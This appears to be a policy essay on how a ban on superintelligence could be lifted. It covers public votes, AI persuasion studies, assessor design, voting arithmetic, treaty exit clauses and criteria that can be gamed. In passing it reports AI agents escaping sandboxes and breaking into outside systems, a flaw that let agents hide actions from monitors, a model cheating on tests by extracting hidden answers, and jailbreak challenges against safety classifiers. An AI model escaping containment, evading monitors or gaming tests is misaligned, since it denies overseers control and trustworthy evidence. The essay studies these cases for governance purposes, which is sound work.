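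Nobody seems to have put the exit conditions to a global sample of the public or a global assembly, but there are designs for an assembly that could consider them. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* includes an independent global assembly among its five templates. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) proposes one whose members would be chosen by lot and serve no more than two or three years.

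### Approval won by AI persuasion

Companies that want to build superintelligence have a strong interest in winning any vote on lifting the ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls people there talking about the need to "sell the public on AGI", as thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. These companies also make AI systems that may now be the most persuasive campaigning tools available.

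*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

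AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After being coached with the same AI, they still raised agreement by 4.1 points less than it did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

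AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and the coached debaters matched its persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

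Even a limited campaign could swing a close referendum. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different groups of humans. Suppose 52 per cent of voters oppose lifting the ban, and one in ten of them has such a conversation with AI just before voting. If they change their minds at the same rate, 2.5 per cent of voters switch sides and lifting the ban wins with 50.5 per cent of the vote. But nobody has shown that views on superintelligence are as easy to change as views on British policy, and the participants were paid and had agreed to talk.

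Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4. A ban could therefore require two votes to lift it, at least six months apart, so that the effect of a burst of persuasion before the first would have mostly worn off by the second. This would not protect against a campaign that kept talking to people throughout, and researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

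AI persuasion can leave voters better able to give informed consent if it teaches them true and relevant facts. But their approval means little if it rests on false claims they cannot recognise. If the system awaiting approval helped to run the campaign, a large majority might show only how persuasive it is. A human-level cap would not prevent this, since companies had already released the models that acted as persuaders in these experiments.

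A citizens' assembly gives organisers more control over what members hear than a public vote does, and they could require every claim to come with a source that both sides can challenge. But members can still hear unchecked claims at home between sessions, and 100 people are much easier to target than an electorate.

### When experts and the public disagree

The public may reject a technology that experts approve. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf. The government had backed the plant and it was already built, but it never produced nuclear power. Supporters could say that a narrow majority of badly informed voters had wasted an expensive plant, while opponents could say that the people living with the risk were entitled to refuse it.

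If the public refuses to lift the ban on superintelligence, the government's response should depend on why. If people misunderstand the evidence, the government can explain it more clearly and ask again. If they understand it and still think the risk is too high, or don't want machines making the important decisions, experts have no special authority to overrule them. People who might die waiting for a cure could object that they never consented to the delay. This is a real drawback of refusing, but the public can still change its mind later.

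It is more dangerous for the public to approve lifting the ban against expert advice than for the public to refuse when experts approve. The public might approve because a rival country seems about to build superintelligence, or because people have heard far more about cures than about risks. A patient's consent does not oblige a surgeon to perform an operation that is likely to be fatal, and here the majority would also be consenting for everyone who voted no. Public approval is almost no evidence that an alignment method works, so it cannot substitute for expert approval.

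Requiring approval from both experts and the public makes premature lifting less likely but needless delay more likely. Suppose experts would wrongly approve an unsafe system 10 per cent of the time and wrongly reject a safe one 20 per cent of the time, while the public would independently make each mistake 30 per cent of the time. Requiring both approvals would then allow 3 per cent of unsafe systems and block 44 per cent of safe ones.

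| Who must approve | Chance of lifting the ban for an unsafe system | Chance of keeping it for a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3% | 44% |
| Experts alone | 10% | 20% |
| The public alone | 30% | 30% |
| Either one | 37% | 6% |

Since premature lifting may be irreversible, the first rule seems the best of the four, despite the delay. But the 3 per cent figure holds only if the two groups make their mistakes independently. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations were among the most popular answers. If voters follow the scientists, they will approve nearly every unsafe system the scientists approve, and the chance of lifting the ban for an unsafe system will again be close to 10 per cent. The public's approval would still count as consent, but it would add little protection against the experts' mistakes.

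## Who decides that the criteria are met

Even if both experts and the public must approve lifting a ban, someone has to examine the evidence and declare that the criteria are met. Candidates include the developers, outside auditors, a national regulator, a council of experts and a council of states.

No candidate for the role of assessor does well on all four requirements. A good assessor is competent to judge the evidence and gains nothing from a particular answer. It can see all the evidence, including what a developer would rather hide. It is also accountable to someone who can penalise or replace it for judging badly.

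| Assessor | Competence | Independence | Access to evidence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Low | Complete | To owners and courts |
| Outside auditor | High | Limited if the developer chooses it | What the contract allows | Mostly through reputation |
| National regulator | Depends on its staff | From companies, but not from national ambitions | Can compel it at home | To legislature and courts |
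| Expert council | High | Depends on who appoints it | None of its own | Weak |
| Council of states | Low without technical staff | Every member has a stake | Inspections and intelligence | To member governments |

The people who build a system usually know it best, so assessors with more competence and access tend to be less independent. Outsiders can learn what developers know only if the developers give them access or a law requires it.

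### Developers judging themselves

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and each time it decided for itself when to restart. In July, agents OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

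Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that earlier in August OpenAI had also stopped any internal work on the unreleased model that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI had written those controls itself.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Nobody outside the company could check whether this condition was met, because it depended on the company's own confidence.

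The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Before restarting, OpenAI had sent teams of AI agents to attack its own training environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept a few connections for logging, metrics and authentication, and that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions.

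This is good evidence of a developer's competence. Outsiders would have struggled to find so many flaws in 11 days, and OpenAI published results that embarrassed it. But the company designed the test, ran it and decided what counted as passing. In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI reported finding no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

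One day before OpenAI announced that it was resuming frontier training, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published vulnerabilities they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A law could have required that verification before training resumed.

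OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI has in effect imposed a small conditional ban on itself, and it alone will decide when the condition is met.

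A developer can be honest and still lean towards lifting a ban too early, because it bears most of the losses from a delay and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Its own tests should be part of the evidence, but somebody else should judge them.

### Embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator who works inside a company might have a developer's access and still be independent. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to such an arrangement, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. The two companies have since given their evaluators quite different powers.

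Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

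Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

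On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

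Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access they request, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

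Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would matter a great deal in a decision to lift a ban, because the first system above a human-level cap would presumably be an internal model for some time, and the public would need to hear about its dangers before its release. A private report to the board would help only if the board acted on it.

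Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's staff and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

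Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The pilot falls short of the promise, as critics say, but better access alone would not make these evaluators suitable assessors for a ban. Under the terms announced so far, they can investigate, publish and complain, but they cannot stop a training run. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

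### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

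The auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A weak control can meet that standard. If a company intends to monitor half of its agents and does so, an auditor could give it a clean report without asking whether half is enough. An assessor for a ban would have to judge whether the controls themselves are adequate.

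At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Auditors could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under the accord.

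### A national regulator

A regulator with legal powers could remove the main weaknesses of these arrangements. It could appoint the auditors, require companies to give them access, and forbid a training run until they report. The new department in the Sanders–Casar bill would have some of this power, since developers would need its approval before public deployment. Public authorities can also act after something has gone wrong, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

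A regulator that is independent of companies may still serve national ambitions. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the American task force overseeing the accord must also ensure that the United States continues to lead the world in superintelligence. If such a body decided whether to lift a ban, a report that a rival was catching up would push it towards approval without making any system safer. A separate agency with its own budget and no duty to promote the industry would be a better assessor, but other countries would still have little reason to trust its verdict.

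### The executive council in the MIRI draft

Under an international ban, a council of experts could decide whether the criteria are met, by judging either the overall risk or progress on a list of problems. Such a council would have only the evidence that companies and governments gave it, and nobody could vote its members out. The MIRI draft instead gives authority to an executive council of states, supported by a technical body that coordinates the restrictions and inspections.

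The council starts with the United States and China because, as Scher and colleagues argue, no agreement on AI can work without them. It may later admit other states that have significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The draft also allows each side to gather its own intelligence, so that neither has to trust the other's claims or rely entirely on joint inspectors. This gives the council better access to evidence about secret projects than any auditor could have.

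The council is much weaker as a judge of alignment, because the spies and chip inspectors who can find a hidden data centre cannot tell whether a safety case is sound. Its members also have the most to gain or lose from the decision. If one member expected to win a race after the ban, it would want to lift the ban early, and the other would want to keep it for the same reason. States outside the council would bear the risk of its decisions but could not remove its members.

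With only two members, the council must either let either state lift the ban alone or require both to agree. If each state independently misjudged a system 20 per cent of the time, a council that required both to agree would approve 4 per cent of unsafe systems and 64 per cent of safe ones. If either state could decide alone, the council would approve 36 per cent of unsafe systems and 96 per cent of safe ones. A larger panel could set a threshold between these two.

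### How many assessors must agree

Suppose that nine assessors vote on a system and that each independently has a 20 per cent chance of getting it wrong, whether it is safe or unsafe. The chance that exactly i of them approve an unsafe system is

C(9, i) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8⁹⁻ⁱ

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i assessors from nine. Adding up the results for every i from the required number of votes to nine gives the chance that the panel approves. For a safe system, 0.2 and 0.8 change places.

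| Votes needed | Unsafe system approved | Safe system approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 98% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 91% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.00005% | 13% |

A simple majority vote is far better than a single assessor, who would approve 20 per cent of unsafe systems and 80 per cent of safe ones. A unanimous vote would almost never approve an unsafe system, but requiring one would also keep the ban on most safe systems, because one mistaken vote would block them.

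Allowing developers to reapply is a reason to require more than a simple majority for approval. If a developer submits the same unsafe system ten times and the assessors' errors are independent each time, the chance of at least one approval is 18 per cent under a simple majority and 0.3 per cent if approval takes seven votes. Reapplying also reduces the number of safe systems that the seven-vote rule blocks, since 93 per cent of safe systems would pass within two attempts.

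All these figures depend on the assessors making their mistakes independently. If all nine rely on one test that gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, they will all be wrong at once, and under every voting rule the panel will approve 20 per cent of unsafe systems and 80 per cent of safe ones, as a single assessor would.

In practice, assessors would share some evidence but interpret it differently. Suppose that a flaw in the shared evidence makes every assessor approve an unsafe system 5 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they err independently as before. A simple majority then approves about 7 per cent of unsafe systems, and neither changing the voting rule nor adding assessors can bring the figure below 5 per cent. A second body of evidence could, for example if one panel used behavioural tests and another used interpretability. If each kind of evidence misled its panel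 5 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, both panels would be misled at once only 0.25 per cent of the time.

Letting assessors gather their own evidence matters more than having many assessors, because nine panel members who read the same company report have little more evidence than one. This makes Transluce's right to run some of its own tests on OpenAI's models valuable, although OpenAI still chooses which models Transluce tests.

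### Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends an agreement that limits AI training for five years. During that time, the parties set up a new organisation, which proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties must agree to the conditions before they take effect, and the organisation later determines whether developers have met them. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A state can withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justify it.

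None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed has an exit criterion, meaning a condition under which the parties should consider the treaty's purpose achieved and end it. His model for postponing the details is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what to restrict and adopted binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, Finke wants limits from the first day and postpones only the conditions for relaxing them. The first five years would show how the limits affect safety research, which should help the organisation write better conditions.

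Finke requires the parties' agreement because he expects some governments to worry about AI much more than others. Conditions imposed by the organisation alone might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others. If unanimous agreement proves unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties decide.

He includes the withdrawal clause only because he assumes that a country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. If such a country acquired enough chips and started to build, the parties would need to respond before it overtook them. He sets the notice period at four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

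### A large state that wants to lift early

Suppose one party's companies lead the field by seven months, roughly the lead Finke assumes the United States has over China. That party's government expects them to dominate the market once the ban ends and thinks the danger is exaggerated.

The large state might press the new organisation to propose weak conditions. The other parties could reject them, so Finke's rule works as he intends at this stage. The organisation's later judgement that the conditions have been met is more vulnerable. If it has nine members who err as in the earlier example, and the large state controls two of them, a simple majority would approve an unsafe system 15 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent. Requiring seven votes would reduce this to 0.5 per cent.

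The large state has a much easier option at the end of the fifth year. The rule that stops one state from imposing weak conditions also lets it block any conditions from being adopted, so the large state can reject every strict condition and then refuse the extension. Without an agreement to extend, the limits expire, as they would under a sunset clause.

The other governments would foresee this and concede earlier. Suppose that letting the agreement lapse without conditions would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the others want conditions that would cut the risk to 1 per cent. If the large state insists on conditions that leave a 10 per cent risk, the others are better off accepting them than letting the agreement lapse. The fact that every party agreed would then be poor evidence that the conditions were adequate.

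The large state could also withdraw before the five years are up. Finke allows withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, but the withdrawing state normally decides for itself whether they have occurred. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing future attacks by terrorists and rogue states, although Russia had not broken the treaty. Four months' notice suits the situation Finke has in mind, in which the parties must react quickly to an outsider. If the departing state is the danger, short notice helps it, because rivals who are seven months behind have only four months to prepare.

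One large state's departure can also end an agreement for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, any party could end the whole treaty by giving notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

Letting only some of the parties decide does not solve the problem. If the large state is among them and its vote is required, it keeps its veto over strict conditions. If it is excluded, it can withdraw rather than accept conditions it had no part in choosing.

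Finke could reply that the large state would never sign an agreement without these exits. He ranks preserving sovereignty second only to measuring risk accurately, and he assumes that the parties have no technical means of halting one another's AI development. A great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation, and it might cheat if the treaty closed every legal exit. This reply is strong under his assumptions, but it also means that no choice of assessor can stop a state that is determined to leave from lifting the ban prematurely, unless the other parties can monitor its chips and act on what they find.

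If they can, it would be better to change what happens after five years. The existing limits could stay in force until a large majority of the parties accepted the new conditions, and a state with large chip clusters could be required to give a year's notice and surrender them before withdrawing, as in the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The large state could then no longer get its way by refusing to agree. But a group of states that preferred the ban to any alternative could keep it in place by refusing to agree, even after the organisation had good evidence that the danger was over.

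## Criteria that can be gamed

Everyone with a stake in a ban will know its exit criteria in advance, and some will try to control the result. Developers benefit from meeting the letter of a test even if their systems are unsafe, while people who want the ban to continue benefit from preventing anyone from passing, even after the danger has gone.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy. If a health ministry rewards hospitals for short waiting lists, for example, some managers will shorten their lists by making it harder for patients to join.

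Suppose that half of all candidate systems are safe, and that 90 per cent of the safe ones and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones would pass a test. A system that passes is then 90 per cent likely to be safe. Once lifting the ban depends on the test, developers train their systems on similar questions, and the share of unsafe systems that pass rises to 60 per cent. A system that passes the same test is then only 60 per cent likely to be safe.

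An unsafe system can pass a test even if its developer is honest. If a developer privately tries 20 versions of an unsafe system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. The developer may believe that the version that passed has fixed the problem.

### Finke's four requirements

Finke uses four requirements to grade possible conditions for relaxing a ban. Accuracy means the condition reflects the true level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it regardless of its purpose and others try to keep the ban in place. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition holds and trusts the evidence. Preservation of sovereignty means governments keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes. Precedent means earlier treaties have used similar conditions successfully.

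| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the ban | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
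| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

No condition scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. The only one with high accuracy is progress in preparedness, Finke's term for safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI.

Nobody can observe whether a system that does not yet exist would be safe, so assessors must rely on substitutes, such as a date, a test score or a number of incidents. The substitutes that are easiest to check usually cover the least of the danger, and they also give developers a clear target. Even a date can help developers. Finke expects companies to spend the waiting period preparing for a burst of development if they are confident the time limit will lapse.

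Opponents of lifting the ban can exploit an easily checked condition too. If the ban can end only after a particular state joins a global project, that state can keep the ban in force by staying out.

Some of Finke's grades are debatable. He grades "no condition" as medium for precedent in his table but low in his text. He also gives preparedness a single grade, though it covers both an expert council's opinion and a contest with a fixed list of questions, and the contest is much easier to verify.

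### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers have a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides after they act what a standard required. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the court.

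In the MIRI draft, the limit of 10²⁴ operations is a rule. Scher and colleagues intend the whole agreement to last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous", which is a standard.

The effort of writing a rule is easiest to justify when officials will apply it thousands of times, as with speed limits. An assessor might decide whether to relax a ban only a few times, which favours a standard. But developers need to know years ahead what kind of safety research will count. Kaplow finds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily work out how a rule applies to them, and a developer can't easily predict what a future assessor will consider "catastrophically dangerous".

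Rules can also be underinclusive, missing some of the conduct that lawmakers wanted to stop, or overinclusive, catching harmless conduct as well. An incomplete safety test can lead to a ban being lifted too early, and a test that safe systems fail for irrelevant reasons can keep the ban in place too long. A standard lets the assessor correct for both errors, but a developer can then get the ban lifted by persuading the assessor instead of passing a test, and a government can pressure assessors it appointed.

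### How precise tests have failed

The trial that Finke offers as a model for a criterion shows how much can depend on the details. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a safeguard in which separate AI models screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. They invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and no participant found such a method.

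In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account of both trials, reports that the safeguard held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal method. Finke's summary, that several people beat all ten questions within five days, is slightly wrong.

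The public probably spent fewer hours on the challenge (about 3,700) than the invited testers did, so extra effort doesn't explain the different result. The public challenge had nearly twice as many active participants (339 compared with 183), and an automatic grader quickly showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. The privately tested prototype had refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and Anthropic does not say whether the public faced the same version of the safeguard.

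A developer could therefore have passed a criterion based on the private trial by testing a system so cautious that nobody would want to use it, then releasing a different one. Even a chatbot that refuses every question would have gotten a perfect score. The criterion would have had to require that the tested system also be useful and that the developer release only that system.

The definition of success matters as well. Willison, who writes a technology blog, was disappointed that only a universal method counted, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that amateurs can't check the answers, so they need a method that works reliably at every step of a complicated process. That is a fair reason to worry most about universal methods, but an expert stuck on one step may need only one answer.

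Sharma and colleagues also rejected one apparent success because it depended on an error in their system's set-up, not on a flaw in the classifiers. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an assessor deciding whether to lift a ban should count it as a failure of the system, since a released system can have set-up errors too.

The safeguard has since improved. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours on a later version and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal method. The later version also refuses far fewer harmless questions. But the public spent more than twice as long on the earlier challenge, so this result alone does not show that the new version could survive another public challenge.

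A model can also cheat on the tests it is given. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer (METR, 2026).

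| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. If a ban permitted only models with a time horizon below 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and illegal under the other two methods. A developer trying to stay under such a limit would prefer the usual method, because cheating more often would make a model look less capable.

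A criterion that required a low rate of detected misbehaviour would tempt developers to train against the detector, and a low rate would then be weak evidence that a model behaves well. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly an OpenAI model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect such problems. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI avoids training its models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions.

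Precise tests can also be wrong when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability, with 500 problems that experts had checked for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them were faulty, mostly because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which showed that the models had seen this material in training.

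The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the set. To meet an exit criterion of 90 per cent, a model would have had to solve some of them, which is much easier for a model that has seen the answers. OpenAI had become suspicious when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The share of its tasks that the best models could solve rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some checks rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the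 benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A treaty that named either benchmark would have committed its parties to a faulty test. To replace it, they would have needed the consent of states that benefited from the faults.

### Rewriting the criterion

A developer may be able to change an inconvenient criterion instead of meeting it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier safety policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to Firstpost, the company had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded its safety controls. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026.

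Anthropic (2026) presents the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review. In a press statement, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexible responses over a fixed trigger.

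In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will now rely on arguments that it considers reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. He credits the old policy with modestly strengthening safeguards and with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks.

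Anthropic is right that if it pauses while its rivals continue, a less careful company may build the same dangerous system. But stronger competition does not make a model safer, and a pledge that a company drops when competition grows offers no protection when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

An enforced ban would weaken Anthropic's argument, because its rivals would face the same limit. Governments could still make the argument if they suspected one another of running covert projects. The parties to a ban should therefore make it at least as hard to loosen an exit criterion as to lift the ban, since loosening a criterion far enough has the same effect as lifting the ban.

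### A period without serious incidents

A ban could end after, say, five years without a serious AI incident. Finke grades this kind of condition high on verifiability, and courts and insurers already measure damage. But he notes that it can be unclear whether to blame the AI system or its user, owner or manufacturer. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as serious.

Even an honest count of incidents would prove little. After five years without one, the parties could conclude by the rule of three, with 95 per cent confidence, only that incidents happen less than once every 20 months on average. To show that they happen less than once a century, the parties would need 300 years without an incident. Even then, the rate would apply only to permitted systems, so Finke's medium grade for accuracy seems generous.

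If a period without incidents is enough to end the ban, companies have a reason to hide incidents. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might have disclosed less if each report had restarted a five-year wait.

If a quiet period is *required*, opponents of lifting the ban have a reason to cause an incident, as Finke warns. Staging a serious cyberattack with a permitted AI system near the end of the fifth year could prolong the ban by almost five years. A state that expected to lose a race after the ban might think this worthwhile, and investigators might never prove who was responsible.

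An investigation would be a better response to a serious incident than restarting the waiting period. The parties could postpone any relaxation of the ban for six months while investigators looked for the cause, then extend the delay only if the investigators found a weakness that also mattered for stronger systems. A saboteur would usually gain months of delay instead of years, though a persistent one could strike again.

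### Making criteria harder to game

Secret test questions stop developers from training on the answers. OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks after its first audit. The questions have to stay secret from the model as well as the developer, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed. Secrecy does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The assessor should also limit the number of attempts, because the developer learns something about the questions from each result.

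Keeping the test questions secret makes the result harder for other governments to verify. The assessor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test beforehand, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After the decision, the assessor would release the questions, and anyone could confirm they were the original ones. Every decision would then require a new test, which is expensive but probably affordable if decisions are rare.

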